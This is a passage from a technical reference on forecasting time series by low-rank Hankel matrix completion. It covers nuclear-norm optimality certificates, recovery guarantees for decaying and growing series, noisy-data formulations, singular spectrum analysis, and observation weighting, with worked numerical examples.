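The proofs for decaying series rest on an **optimality certificate**, a matrix whose existence shows that a proposed completion minimises the nuclear norm. The two-by-two case illustrates the idea. There the nuclear norm is a convex function of one variable, the forecast, and has a minimum where its slope changes from negative to positive. For the observations 4, 2, the slope is −0.6 just below the correct forecast and 1 just above it, so the correct forecast minimises the nuclear norm. For 2, 4, the slope is 0.6 just below the correct forecast of 8 and 1 just above it, so a smaller forecast would lower the nuclear norm.

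With several unknowns and larger matrices, the certificate replaces this comparison of slopes. Let $X$ be the completed matrix, with singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Sigma$ contains only the nonzero singular values. Define

$$B = UV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad Q_1 = I - UU^{\mathsf T}, \qquad Q_2 = I - VV^{\mathsf T} .$$

$B$ is $X$ with all its nonzero singular values set to 1. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ remove whatever lies in the column space and the row space of $X$. The completion minimises the nuclear norm if and only if there is a matrix $M$, with no singular value above 1, such that the entries of

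$$B + Q_1 M Q_2$$

add up to zero along every missing anti-diagonal. If the singular values of $M$ are all below 1, and a further independence condition holds, the minimiser is unique. Usevich, Gillard and colleagues (2025), in *Structured nuclear norm matrix completion*, state the condition in this form. The appendix to the 2018 article by Gillard and Usevich has a misprint that gives $UU^{\mathsf T}$ and $VV^{\mathsf T}$ for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$.

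For the series 4, 2 with the forecast 1, the only missing anti-diagonal is the corner. The corner entry of $B$ is 1/5, and $Q_1 M Q_2$ can contribute any amount between −4/5 and 4/5. To cancel the 1/5, it must contribute −1/5, so an $M$ of size 1/4 is enough. For the series 2, 4 with the forecast 8, the corner entry of $B$ is 4/5, but $Q_1 M Q_2$ can only contribute between −1/5 and 1/5. Canceling the 4/5 would require an $M$ of size 4, so no certificate exists.

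For any decaying exponential in a half-filled matrix, Dai and Pelckmans constructed a certificate whose largest singular value is $|\lambda|^{m+1}$, which is below 1 exactly when the series decays.

### Series with several components

The results for a single exponential don't cover waves or straight lines, which have rank 2.

Usevich and Comon proved that for a half-filled matrix of any size $n$ and any rank $r$ below $(n+1)/2$, there is a radius $\rho_{\max} > 0$ such that the nuclear norm recovers every series of rank $r$ whose roots all lie within $\rho_{\max}$ of zero. The roots can be real, complex or repeated, and they can be arbitrarily close together.

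The proof starts from a series whose roots are all zero, so every value after the first $r$ is zero. Both criteria continue such a series with zeros, and the certificate is easy to find. Moving the roots slightly away from zero tilts the column space of the matrix slightly, and a certificate still exists if the tilt is small enough.

The theorem doesn't give a useful value for the radius. Usevich and Comon say the value from its proof may be very small, so they looked for the practical limit numerically. In half-filled six-by-six matrices with two conjugate roots or one double root, recovery stopped at a radius strictly below 1. This radius was smaller for a double root and for conjugate roots that were close together. In another test, with nine rows and ranks from 1 to 4, they drew 100 random sets of roots for each setting and recorded the largest error. Recovery again worked up to a certain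 radius, and the limit was similar for real and complex roots.

The nuclear norm can therefore give a different forecast from the rank when a wave decays too slowly, even though both would give the same forecast for a single exponential with the same rate of decay. This matters for seasonal data, where the waves hardly decay.

A forecaster rarely leaves half the matrix blank. In 2018, Gillard and Usevich extended the theorem to rectangular matrices with any number $m$ of missing values, for ranks $r$ up to half of $\min(L, K) + 1$. The radius is the same as for a half-filled matrix with $m + 1$ or $2r$ rows, whichever is larger. It depends on the horizon and the rank but not on the length of the record, so adding older observations can't weaken the guarantee.

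Older observations can make a great difference in practice, as two series of rank 2 show. In each case, only the next value is missing:

| Observed values | Matrix | Correct forecast | Nuclear norm forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, −1 (wave of period 6) | 3 by 3 | −1 | −0.55 |
| 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 | 4 by 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 by 3 | 5 | 4.23 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 by 4 | 7 | 7 |

Exact completion needs only four observations for either series. The nuclear norm forecast is too close to zero with four observations but correct with six. Neither series decays, so the theorem about small roots doesn't explain why the forecast is correct with six.

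### How fast can a series grow?

For a single exponential, Gillard and Usevich found an explicit condition. Consider the block of $m + 1$ rows and $m + 1$ columns in the lower right corner of the matrix. It is a half-filled matrix of its own, and its certificate has size $\rho^{m+1}$, where $\rho = |\lambda|$. That is too large if the series grows. But the full matrix also contains older observations, so its one nonzero singular value $\sigma$ is larger than the corresponding value $\sigma'$ for the block. The certificate for the full matrix is the one for the block, multiplied by $\sigma'/\sigma$ and surrounded by zeros. Its size is

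$$C(\rho) = \left|\rho^{m+1} - \rho^{-(m+1)}\right| \cdot \frac{\rho^{L+K}}{\sqrt{|\rho^{2L} - 1|\,|\rho^{2K} - 1|}}$$

if $\rho \ne 1$, and

$$C(1) = \frac{m+1}{\sqrt{LK}} .$$

If $C(\rho) < 1$ and $m$ is smaller than both $L$ and $K$, the nuclear norm gives the correct forecast.

The journal published an erratum to Gillard and Usevich's article in 2021, but readers can check this formula by multiplying $\rho^{m+1}$ by $\sigma'/\sigma$. It also agrees with the two-by-two case, where $C(\rho) = \rho^2$ is 1/4 for the series (4, 2) and 4 for the series (2, 4), the same sizes as before.

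For a decaying exponential, $C(\rho)$ is always below 1, so the only restriction is that $m$ must be smaller than both dimensions. For an exponential that neither grows nor decays, $m + 1$ must be less than $\sqrt{LK}$. With $L = 20$ and $K = 50$, the square root is about 31.6, so the inequality alone would allow 30 forecasts. But the proof needs a square block of $m + 1$ rows, and the matrix has only 20 rows, so the guarantee covers at most 19 forecasts. For a series of the same length in a 35 by 35 matrix, the guarantee would cover up to 33 forecasts, which is one argument for a nearly square matrix.

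Here, an undamped exponential is a constant, a series that alternates in sign, or a complex series. A real wave is the sum of two complex exponentials, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

Growth shortens the guaranteed horizon quickly. The table gives the largest $m$ for which $C(\rho) < 1$, first for a 13 by 13 matrix and then for a square matrix as large as one likes:

| Growth per step | 13 by 13 matrix | Very large matrix |
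|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | no limit |
| 1% | 10 | 47 |
| 5% | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

At 10% growth, the 13 by 13 matrix holds 22 observations and 3 forecasts, and adding more history never extends the guarantee beyond 4 forecasts. The older values of a fast-growing series are tiny compared with the recent ones, so they add almost nothing to $\sigma$ and barely shrink the certificate.

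The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the nuclear norm may succeed even where the table gives no guarantee. Gillard and Usevich tested this with $L = K = 13$. They completed the series $\rho^k$ for many combinations of $\rho$ and $m$, and counted a completion as successful if its matrix was within $10^{-4}$ of the lowest-rank one in Frobenius norm. For small $m$, the nuclear norm succeeded at higher growth rates than the bound allows.

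The size of the gap can be calculated when $m = 1$, because the corner is then the only blank and the problem reduces to the two-by-two case. Let $F$ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix without its last row and last column. For a growing exponential, the nuclear norm gives the correct forecast if that forecast is at most $F$, and gives $F$ otherwise. For 1, 2, 4, 8 in a three-by-three matrix, the remaining block has the entries 1, 2, 2 and 4, so $F = \sqrt{1 + 4 + 4 + 16} = 5$. The correct forecast is 16, so the nuclear norm gives 5, which is the wrong forecast found at the beginning of this reference.

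With $L = K = 13$, this exact condition allows growth of up to about 41% per step, while the bound guarantees only 27%. For matrices of any size and shape, the limit on the growth factor stays below $\sqrt{2}$, or 41.4% growth per step. The unmodified nuclear norm therefore cannot correctly forecast even a single value of a series that doubles at every step, given a thousand exact observations.

Gillard and Usevich also tested higher ranks in the same 13 by 13 matrix. Each series was a sum of $r$ complex exponentials with a common $\rho$ and random frequencies, and they drew 20 series for each setting. As the rank rose, the nuclear norm could correctly fill in fewer missing values. It still succeeded for many combinations of large $m$ and large $r$ when the exponentials were decaying, but it was much less reliable when they were undamped or growing. The direction of these results agrees with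 the theory, although 20 draws give only a rough estimate of the probability of success, and the random frequencies differ from the evenly spaced ones in a seasonal pattern.

### Can the criterion be repaired?

The failures come from the size of the missing values, so one remedy is to reduce their effect on the nuclear norm. An older method, damping, turns growth into decay before the completion, but Usevich and colleagues write that good bounds for the amount of damping are hard to obtain. Their method multiplies the last few columns of the matrix by a small number $\varepsilon$. This changes the nuclear norm but not the rank, so the lowest-rank forecast stays the same.

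For the observations 2, 4, the scaled matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4\varepsilon \\ 4 & \varepsilon x \end{pmatrix}$$

Without scaling, the nuclear norm stops falling at $x = 2$. With scaling, it continues to fall until $x$ reaches $2/\varepsilon$ or the rank-1 value of 8, whichever is smaller. The forecast is therefore 4 if $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and 8 if $\varepsilon$ is 1/4 or less.

Usevich and colleagues proved that this works for small enough $\varepsilon$ if the lowest-rank completion is unique, the scaled columns include every column with a missing value, and the remaining columns have the same rank as the completed matrix. These conditions hold for the usual series of exponentials, waves and polynomials if the unscaled part of the matrix is large enough. They show that the size of the certificate shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it falls below 1 when $\varepsilon$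 is small enough.

One example used ten exact observations to forecast five values of a wave that grows by about 10% per step. The ordinary nuclear norm clearly failed, while the scaled version recovered all five values with $\varepsilon \approx 0.069$. In simulations with sums of up to eight exponentials, series with more components or faster growth needed a smaller $\varepsilon$.

The value 0.069 came from a formula for how small $\varepsilon$ should be. The formula is useful for studying the method, but it requires the completed matrix, including the correct future values, which a forecaster doesn't have. A forecaster would have to choose a small $\varepsilon$ without knowing whether it is small enough.

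Giving the same forecast as the rank is also desirable only if the data are exact. The doubling series with one error, 1, 2, 4.1, 8, satisfies all three assumptions in a three-by-three matrix. A small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore gives the exact completion of 17.21, and later forecasts would go wrong in the same way as before.

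## How is the problem set up when the data are noisy?

When the data are noisy, the completed series doesn't have to match the observed values exactly. The forecaster decides how far it may depart from them or how simple it must be. The forecast also depends on whether simplicity is measured by the rank or the nuclear norm of the Hankel matrix. With a limit on the rank, the future values add nothing to the quantity being minimised, so the forecast continues the fitted past. With the nuclear norm, they do add to it, which pulls the forecast towards zero.

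### Five formulations

The **misfit** is the weighted distance between the fitted and the observed past:

$$d(p) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(p_i - p_{0,i})^2}$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and all equal 1 in the worked examples below. The sum stops at $n$, so the misfit doesn't include the future values.

| Formulation | Problem | User chooses | Convex? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least rank within a tolerance | minimise rank $S(p)$ subject to $d(p) \le \tau$ | $\tau$ | no | no known formula, usually many solutions |
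| Closest fit at fixed rank | minimise $d(p)$ subject to rank $S(p) \le r$ | $r$ | no | no general formula, many local minima |
| Nuclear norm with a tolerance | minimise $\lVert S(p)\rVert_*$ subject to $d(p) \le \tau$ | $\tau$ | yes | every local minimum is global |
| Nuclear norm with a bound | minimise $d(p)$ subject to $\lVert S(p)\rVert_* \le \delta$ | $\delta$ | yes | every local minimum is global |
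| Nuclear norm as a penalty | minimise $d(p) + \gamma \lVert S(p)\rVert_*$ | $\gamma$ | yes | every local minimum is global |

Finding the closest fit at a fixed rank is called structured low-rank approximation. In their 2022 review, Gillard and Usevich assign a weight to each value of the series, with zero for a missing value and infinity for one that must not change. Forecasting is the case where the last $m$ weights are zero.

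The formulations with a tolerance include two simpler problems. If $\tau = 0$, the fitted past must equal the observed past, which gives exact completion. If $m = 0$, there is nothing to forecast, and the result is a smoothed version of the data. In 2018, Gillard and Usevich smoothed 120 months of fortified wine sales this way.

The two rank problems aren't convex because the average of two series can have a Hankel matrix of higher rank than either series does. For example, the 2 × 2 Hankel matrices of 1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1 both have rank 1, but the matrix of their average, 1, 0, 1, has rank 2.

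### Minimise the rank or fix it?

Suppose the observations are 1, 1 and the tolerance is 0.1 in Euclidean distance. Every pair $a, b$ within that distance of the data extends to a rank-1 series whose next value is $b^2/a$. These forecasts range from about 0.79 to 1.24, and the least-rank criterion gives no reason to prefer any of them. If we instead fix the rank at 1 and look for the closest fit, we get 1, 1 and a forecast of 1.

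In their review, Gillard and Usevich prefer the fixed-rank problem partly for this reason. They also note that a solution to one problem leads to a solution to the other. To find the lowest rank that fits the data within a tolerance, a forecaster can compute the closest fit for $r = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and stop at the first rank whose misfit is within the tolerance.

Fixing the rank also gives a forecast for the series 1, 2, 4, 8.1, which exact completion couldn't continue. The closest rank-1 fit multiplies by about 2.016 at each step and forecasts 16.3, close to the true value of 16.

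The forecaster has to know the rank, which the application sometimes suggests. In *Hankel low-rank matrix approximation for gravitational-wave data analysis* (2026), the rank comes from an estimate of the number of single-frequency signals in the data. For sales or temperatures, there is usually no such count.

### With a fixed rank, fitting and forecasting separate

Suppose a fitted past $p_1, \dots, p_n$ follows a recurrence of order $r$ that can produce new values. Continuing the recurrence fills in the future without raising the rank above $r$, and it doesn't change the misfit because the future values have zero weight. The forecaster can therefore first find the best rank-$r$ fit of the past and then continue it. If the fitted past meets the conditions of the completion theorem, no other continuation keeps the rank at $r$.

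The length of the forecast therefore doesn't affect the fit, so next month's forecast is the same whether the forecaster wants one month or twelve.

The argument has one gap, because a best fit may not exist. Suppose the observations are 0, 1. A rank-1 series can start with $\varepsilon$, 1 and continue with $1/\varepsilon$, which gives a misfit of only $\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller always improves the fit, but the misfit never reaches zero, since no rank-1 series starts with 0, 1. As the fit improves, the forecasts grow without limit. *Analysis of Structured Low Rank Approximation as an Optimization Problem* (Gillard and Zhigljavsky, 2011) points out that a closest low-rank Hankel matrix always exists when the distance counts every entry. That guarantee doesn't apply when the future entries have zero weight.

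One remedy is to penalize the future entries slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues did this when they forecast a cow's daily temperature with the rank fixed. They gave the missing entries no weight in the misfit, but added a small penalty on the distance of every matrix entry, including future ones, from a reference level of 49, the median of the last quarter of the known values. With this penalty, the best fit to the past can no longer be chosen entirely independently of its continuation.

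### Why the fixed-rank problem is hard

The series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has rank 2. If a forecaster fits it with rank 1, two fits are equally good, each with a squared misfit of 1.37. One grows by a factor of about 1.195 at each step and forecasts 0.89. The other has the same absolute values but alternates in sign, and it forecasts −0.89. Neither forecast is close to 0, the next value in the pattern. A local search would find one fit or the other depending on where it started.

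The squared misfit can have many more local minima when the series is longer. Gillard and Zhigljavsky considered a single sine wave without noise and assumed that everything about it was known except its frequency. In this and similar examples, the misfit had between $N$ and $2N$ local minima as a function of frequency, where $N$ is the length of the series. More data therefore made the search harder. The right frequency remained clearly the best, but a search had to start very close to it to succeed.

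The review by Gillard and Usevich gives a more general result. When the misfit is the Frobenius distance between the matrices, the number of stationary points, where the misfit has zero slope in every direction, grows polynomially with the length of the series and exponentially with the rank.

If the noise is strong, even a search that finds the best fit can give the wrong answer. In another of Gillard and Zhigljavsky's examples, the series was a sum of two sine waves with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.45 cycles per step, observed ten times with a noise variance of 2. For one draw of the noise, the best fit had frequencies of about 0.286 and 0.305, so the second wave was effectively missing from it.

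### How the nuclear norm shrinks the forecast

The nuclear norm versions avoid the local minima, but they change the forecast. We can see how in a small example, the series 1, 1 with one missing value. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fitted values and $x$ the forecast. We minimise half the squared misfit plus $\gamma$ times the nuclear norm, squaring the misfit to make the algebra easier.

For $0 < b \le a$, the two-by-two case in the previous section already gives the best forecast for any fitted past. It is $x = b^2/a$, and the nuclear norm is then $a + b^2/a$. What remains is to minimise

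$$\tfrac12 (a-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (b-1)^2 + \gamma\left(a + \frac{b^2}{a}\right) .$$

Write $t = b/a$ for the ratio between successive values. Setting both slopes to zero gives

$$a = 1 - \gamma(1 - t^2), \qquad b = 1 - 2\gamma t, \qquad x = tb .$$

Substituting $b = ta$ turns these into one equation, $\gamma t^3 + (1+\gamma)t = 1$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ its solution is $t \approx 0.853$, so the fitted values are 0.97 and 0.83 and the forecast is 0.71.

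The observations are level, but the fitted series falls by about 15% at each step because the penalty includes the future value. Starting from 1, 1, 1, a small cut in $a$ doesn't reduce the nuclear norm, because it raises the forecast $b^2/a$ by the same amount. A cut in $b$ lowers the forecast without changing $a$. The most efficient way to reduce the nuclear norm is therefore to tilt the series downwards, even though this worsens the fit to the last observation.

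A penalty on the past alone would not do this. If we write 1, 1 as a single-row matrix with no missing value, the same penalty gives 0.93 and 0.93, and continuing at that level forecasts 0.93. Adding the future value to the problem changes the fitted past as well as the forecast, which can't happen with a fixed rank.

Shrinking the forecast toward zero usually makes it more accurate if the observations are mostly noise around zero. Shrinkage does more harm to a series with a high level, such as a temperature near 49. A forecaster can reduce the harm by subtracting the average before the completion and adding it back afterwards. For the series 1, 1, subtracting the average leaves 0, 0, and adding it back restores the forecast of 1.

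The nuclear norm also keeps the forecast finite in cases where fixing the rank does not. For the observations 0 and 1, the penalty with $\gamma = 0.1$ gives fitted values of 0 and 0.8 and a forecast of 0, while the rank-1 forecasts are unbounded.

### Why the three convex versions are equivalent

Gillard and Usevich state that for any tolerance $\tau$ there are values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$ for which the three nuclear norm problems have the same solution. The series 1, 1 shows the correspondence. Each row below describes one solution and the settings that produce it, with $\gamma$ multiplying the nuclear norm in the squared form used above:

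| $\gamma$ | Fitted past | Forecast | Equivalent $\tau$ | Equivalent $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.97, 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.173 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.678 | 0.92 |

We have to solve the problem before we can fill in the last two columns. The equivalent $\tau$ is the misfit of the solution, and the equivalent $\delta$ is its nuclear norm. Both depend on the data. For the series 1, 0.5, a penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ corresponds to a tolerance of 0.120 instead of 0.173. Gillard and Usevich also note that the relation between the three settings isn't known beforehand.

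The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on whether the misfit is squared. Gillard and Usevich's penalty version uses the misfit without squaring it, as in the first table. The solution in the middle row then requires $\gamma \approx 0.58$, and any $\gamma$ up to 0.5 leaves the observations unchanged and forecasts 1. The same value of $\gamma$ may therefore have quite different effects in different articles.

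Because the three versions are equivalent, they have the same set of possible forecasts, and a forecaster can use whichever is easiest to solve. The equivalence doesn't help in choosing the best of those forecasts, since someone who doesn't know the right $\tau$ can't find it by converting from a $\gamma$ that is also unknown.

The tolerance has the clearest meaning of the three settings. If the measurement errors have standard deviation $s$ and all weights are 1, the true series has a misfit of about $s\sqrt{n}$. For 72 monthly values with errors of about 100, that is roughly 850. But a solution with this tolerance isn't necessarily close to the true series. The nuclear norm version always shrinks the series until the misfit reaches the tolerance, unless the tolerance is large enough to allow a series of zeros.

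In 2018 Gillard and Usevich set the tolerance $\tau$ by choosing a rank. They smoothed the observed series with SSA at that rank and used the misfit of the smoothed series as $\tau$. The nuclear norm solution is then at least as close to the data as the SSA fit, but it need not have the chosen rank. In the wine example, many of its singular values were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

The nuclear norm can leave the matrix with full rank. In the 2022 review, Gillard and Usevich used the penalty version with $\gamma = 100$ on the cow-temperature series. The matrix had 28 rows, and the completion with the smallest forecast error had rank 28. The penalty shrank the singular values but did not produce a short recurrence.

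### The two-step alternative: singular spectrum analysis

SSA forecasting fits the past first and forecasts afterwards. It starts from a Hankel matrix of the observed values only, so there are no blanks. The series 1, 2, 4.1, 8, which is the doubling series with one error, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4.1 \\ 2 & 4.1 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

for a window length of 2.

The first operation is to keep the $r$ largest singular values and set the others to zero. By a classical theorem of Eckart and Young, this gives the closest matrix of rank $r$ in Frobenius norm. For $r = 1$ the result is

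$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.011 & 2.063 & 4.065 \\ 1.994 & 4.068 & 8.018 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is 1.972 times the first, but the matrix is no longer Hankel because its two entries for the second value of the series differ (2.063 and 1.994). SSA therefore averages each anti-diagonal, which gives the smoothed series 1.01, 2.03, 4.07, 8.02. Averaging restores the Hankel structure but usually breaks the low rank. Here the ratios between successive values are 2.01, 2.00 and 1.97, so the smoothed series is only approximately exponential.

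The forecast comes from a recurrence whose coefficients depend on the singular vectors. Let $u_1, \dots, u_r$ be the left singular vectors that were kept, let $\pi_i$ be the last entry of $u_i$, and let $u_i'$ be the other $L - 1$ entries. The coefficients are

$$\frac{1}{1 - \nu^2} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_i\, u_i', \qquad \nu^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_i^2 ,$$

and they multiply the latest $L - 1$ smoothed values in order of time. If $\nu^2 = 1$, the formula fails, which is how series that aren't continuable appear in SSA. In the example there is one coefficient, 1.972, so the next value is 1.972 × 8.018 = 15.81.

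The table compares the next six forecasts with those of exact completion and of the closest rank-1 fit:

| Method | Next six values |
|---|---|
| True doubling series | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Exact completion | 17.2, 30.4, 78.6, 88.8, 459.4, −199.6 |
| SSA with rank 1 | 15.8, 31.2, 61.5, 121.3, 239.2, 471.7 |
| Closest rank-1 fit | 15.9, 31.5, 62.6, 124.1, 246.2, 488.3 |

SSA and the closest fit both avoid the large swings of exact completion because both use a rank of 1, so the error can't introduce a second root. The closest fit does slightly better here, but one error in one short series isn't enough to show that it does so in general. SSA has the advantage of needing only one singular value decomposition, with no search among local minima.

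### Does it help to fit and forecast together?

In *Data-Driven Simulation Using the Nuclear Norm Heuristic*, Dreesen and Markovsky give the general argument for using a single step instead of two. A two-step method first builds the model that best explains the data and then uses it. Even if each step is optimal, the combination may not be, because the first step ignores what the model is for.

The argument doesn't apply to the fixed-rank problem, because fitting the past and then continuing the fit already solves the joint problem whenever a best fit exists and can be continued. It does apply to SSA, whose first step only approximates the best fit, and to the nuclear norm, which makes the fit to the past and the forecast depend on each other. Even in these cases, a joint method is only as good as the criterion it minimises. For the series 1, 1, minimising the joint criterion gives a declining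 forecast, although nothing in the data suggests a decline.

Dreesen and Markovsky's experiment doesn't settle the matter. They simulated random systems of order 10, each with an input and an output, and recorded 50 time steps with noise about a thousandth as powerful as the signal. The task was to predict 30 outputs for a new, known input. The one-step method filled in the outputs by minimising the nuclear norm, after multiplying the recorded data by 1,000 so that the unknown outputs counted for relatively little. The two-step method estimated a recurrence from a singular value decomposition, then used it to predict the outputs.

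The one-step method had the lower error in 52 of 100 runs, which is what we would expect if the methods were equally good, since chance alone would often produce anything from 40 to 60. Both methods were given the true order of the system, and the one-step method kept the noisy observations fixed. Dreesen and Markovsky call this a naive use of the method and say that ideally the noisy data should be corrected too.

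### How well does the nuclear norm fit noisy data?

A more direct test compares the fit of the nuclear norm solution with the best possible fit at the same rank. Markovsky (2012), in *How effective is the nuclear norm heuristic in solving data approximation problems?*, did this for small simulated problems. For each problem, Markovsky looked for the smallest tolerance at which the nuclear norm solution had the required rank, and compared that solution's misfit with the misfits of other methods.

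| Problem | Best possible | Nuclear norm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin, 10 points | 0.3209 | 0.4603 | 0.4531 and 0.4546, least squares |
| Exponential, 10 values | 0.2734 | 0.3130 | 0.2742, Kung's method |
| System with input and output, 20 steps | unknown | 0.7789 | 0.3019, N4SID |

The exponential problem is the closest to forecasting. The true series was $0.4^k$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The misfit was about 14% above the optimum with the nuclear norm, but only 0.3% above it with Kung's method, which is closely related to SSA and derives a recurrence from the truncated singular value decomposition of a Hankel matrix. N4SID, the alternative in the last problem, also starts from a low-rank approximation that does not enforce the Hankel structure.

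Shrinkage explains the result for the line. The points form an ordinary two-by-ten matrix with two singular values, the smaller of which is 0.3209. The best rank-1 fit removes the smaller value and leaves the larger one unchanged. For an ordinary matrix with no missing entries, minimising the nuclear norm within a tolerance subtracts the same amount from every singular value, stopping at zero. Removing the smaller value therefore requires subtracting at least 0.3209 from both, so the misfit is at least $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3209 \approx 0.454$. Markovsky's 0.4603 is slightly higher, probably because the tolerances in the experiment were about 0.013 apart. With the exact figure, the nuclear norm's misfit lies between those of the two least-squares fits.

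Markovsky concluded that the alternatives were more effective than the nuclear norm, but the evidence is narrow. The comparison used one simulated data set for each problem and measured closeness to the noisy observations rather than forecast accuracy. It also required the nuclear norm solution to have exactly the right rank, which forces more shrinkage than a forecaster might choose.

The experiments didn't include local optimisation of the fixed-rank problem, but Markovsky argues for it. A local search that starts from the nuclear norm solution minimises the misfit directly, so it ends with a fit at least as good as the one it started from. *Factorization approach to structured low-rank approximation with applications* (Ishteva, Usevich and Markovsky, 2013) develops a local method of this kind that also handles weights. The search removes the shrinkage from the nuclear norm. For the series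 1, 1, a search that starts from 0.97, 0.83, 0.71 and keeps the rank at 1 ends at 1, 1, 1.

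## How should past observations be weighted, and how large should the window be?

The weights should reflect how accurate each observation is and how relevant it is to the forecast. Measuring the misfit on the Hankel matrix ignores both and gives the newest observation very little weight. Exponential weights favour recent data, but damping is what lets the nuclear norm forecast continued growth. The best window length depends on the criterion. For the nuclear norm, a nearly square matrix gives the longest guaranteed horizon. With a fixed rank and fixed weights, every sufficiently large window gives the same result.

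### The weights hidden in the Frobenius norm

SSA measures the distance between Hankel matrices in the Frobenius norm, which adds up squared differences over all cells. An observation therefore counts as many times as it appears in the matrix. With six observations and a window length of 3, the matrix of the past is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p_1 & p_2 & p_3 & p_4 \\ p_2 & p_3 & p_4 & p_5 \\ p_3 & p_4 & p_5 & p_6 \end{pmatrix}$$

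The squared Frobenius distance is a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. The newest value gets a third of the weight of each of the two middle values, although it is usually the most useful for forecasting.

In general, these weights rise from 1 to $L$, stay level, and fall back to 1. In 2018, Gillard and Usevich compared this trapezoid weighting with uniform weights, $w_i = 1$, and exponential weights, $w_i = \exp(\alpha i)$. The table shows how the three schemes treat the 72 months of accidental deaths, with their window length of 24 and $\alpha = 0.05$:

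| Weighting | Newest month relative to oldest | Share of total weight in the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trapezoid | 1 | 6.6% |
| Uniform | 1 | 16.7% |
| Exponential | 35 | 46.4% |

For example, the best constant fit to the observations 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 16 is their weighted average. This is 10.5 with the trapezoid weights above, 11 with uniform weights, and about 13.05 when each weight is twice the one before.

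The three schemes also need different tolerances. If every month of the accidental-deaths series had an error of 100, the misfit would be about 3,430 with trapezoid weights, 850 with uniform weights and 2,700 with exponential weights. Gillard and Usevich therefore calculated a separate $\tau$ for each scheme from the same SSA fit.

### Which weights suit which data?

Equal weights are the natural choice if the measurement errors are independent and equally large. Zvonarev and Golyandina (2015), in *Iterative algorithms for weighted and unweighted finite-rank time-series approximations*, tested how much trapezoid weights increase the estimation error in this case. They simulated 1,000 noisy copies of a wave with 40 values and estimated the wave by Cadzow's method, which repeats the smoothing steps of SSA many times. With trapezoid weights and a window length of 20, the typical error was 0.378.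 Two algorithms designed for equal weights reduced it to 0.346 and 0.319. These are errors in recovering the past wave, so they don't directly measure forecast accuracy.

The more accurate of the two algorithms adds $L - 1$ missing values to each end of the series. Every observation then appears $L$ times in the longer matrix, so counting only the known cells gives equal weights. A forecasting matrix without this padding has missing values only at the end, where the future values go, so the oldest observations get less weight. With six observations, two future values and four rows, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, and the newest observation counts three times as much as the oldest.

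If some measurements are more accurate than others, least squares is most precise when each observation's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. In Zvonarev and Golyandina's model of fortified wine sales, the typical error shrinks by 0.33% a month along with the trend, so the weights should grow by about 0.66% a month. The last of the 168 months would then count three times as much as the first. Zvonarev later developed a numerical search for weights that improve accuracy when the errors are correlated.

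Exponential weights also make sense if the series' behaviour changes slowly, because old observations then describe a pattern that no longer holds. But the forecast then depends on fewer observations, so their errors cancel less. Gillard and Usevich offer no rule for choosing $\alpha$. A forecaster can test several values on recent observations, keeping the latest ones aside for a final check.

### Matrix norms with chosen weights

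In the nuclear norm problems, the forecaster can choose any positive weights because the misfit is separate from the nuclear norm. SSA and Cadzow's method are less flexible because they depend on the singular value decomposition, which gives the closest low-rank matrix in the Frobenius norm but not under arbitrary cell weights.

Gillard and Zhigljavsky (2016), in *Weighted norms in subspace-based methods for time series analysis*, studied a compromise. They give row $i$ a weight $q_i$ and column $j$ a weight $r_j$, so that the cell where they meet has weight $q_i r_j$. Multiplying each row by $\sqrt{q_i}$ and each column by $\sqrt{r_j}$ turns this into an ordinary Frobenius problem, which the singular value decomposition can solve. The weight of the $k$th observation is the sum along its anti-diagonal:

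$$w_k = \sum_{i+j-1=k} q_i r_j .$$

For six observations and three rows, the row weights 1, 1, 1 and column weights 1, 0, 0, 1 give every observation a weight of 1. But the zeros remove the two middle columns from the comparison. The remaining columns, $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and $p_4, p_5, p_6$, lack the overlapping stretches that reveal a recurrence.

Strictly positive row and column weights cannot weight all observations exactly equally once the matrix has at least two rows and two columns. The first and last observations each appear only in one corner, so if every observation had weight 1, then $q_1 r_1 = 1$ and $q_L r_K = 1$. The other two corners share their anti-diagonals with other cells of positive weight, so $q_L r_1$ and $q_1 r_K$ must both be below 1. But their product equals $q_1 r_1 \cdot q_L r_K = 1$, a contradiction. The same argument rules out exact exponential weights.

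The weights can still be made nearly equal. If we replace the two zeros in the example with 0.1, the weights become 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1, 1. Zvonarev and Golyandina tested this kind of replacement on 1,000 simulated versions of the wine series. The error in the estimated signal was 127.7 with the ordinary Frobenius norm, 124.1 with the zeros replaced by 0.2, and 129.4 with them replaced by 0.05. Very small values made the weights more even but separated the signal from the noise less well.

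Gillard and Zhigljavsky instead search numerically for the positive row and column weights that best match a desired series of weights. They fix the row weights and optimise the column weights, then do the reverse, and repeat. The search has many local minima, so they start it from 1,000 random points. Because the weights must be positive, the missing future values in a forecast can't have a weight of exactly zero. They fill in these values with an initial forecast from another method and give them weights that decline towards zero, so the result depends partly on that initial forecast.

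### Damping a series before completion

Damping multiplies the $k$th value of a series by $c^k$, where $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. Gillard and Usevich write $c = e^{-\alpha/2}$. The damped series is then

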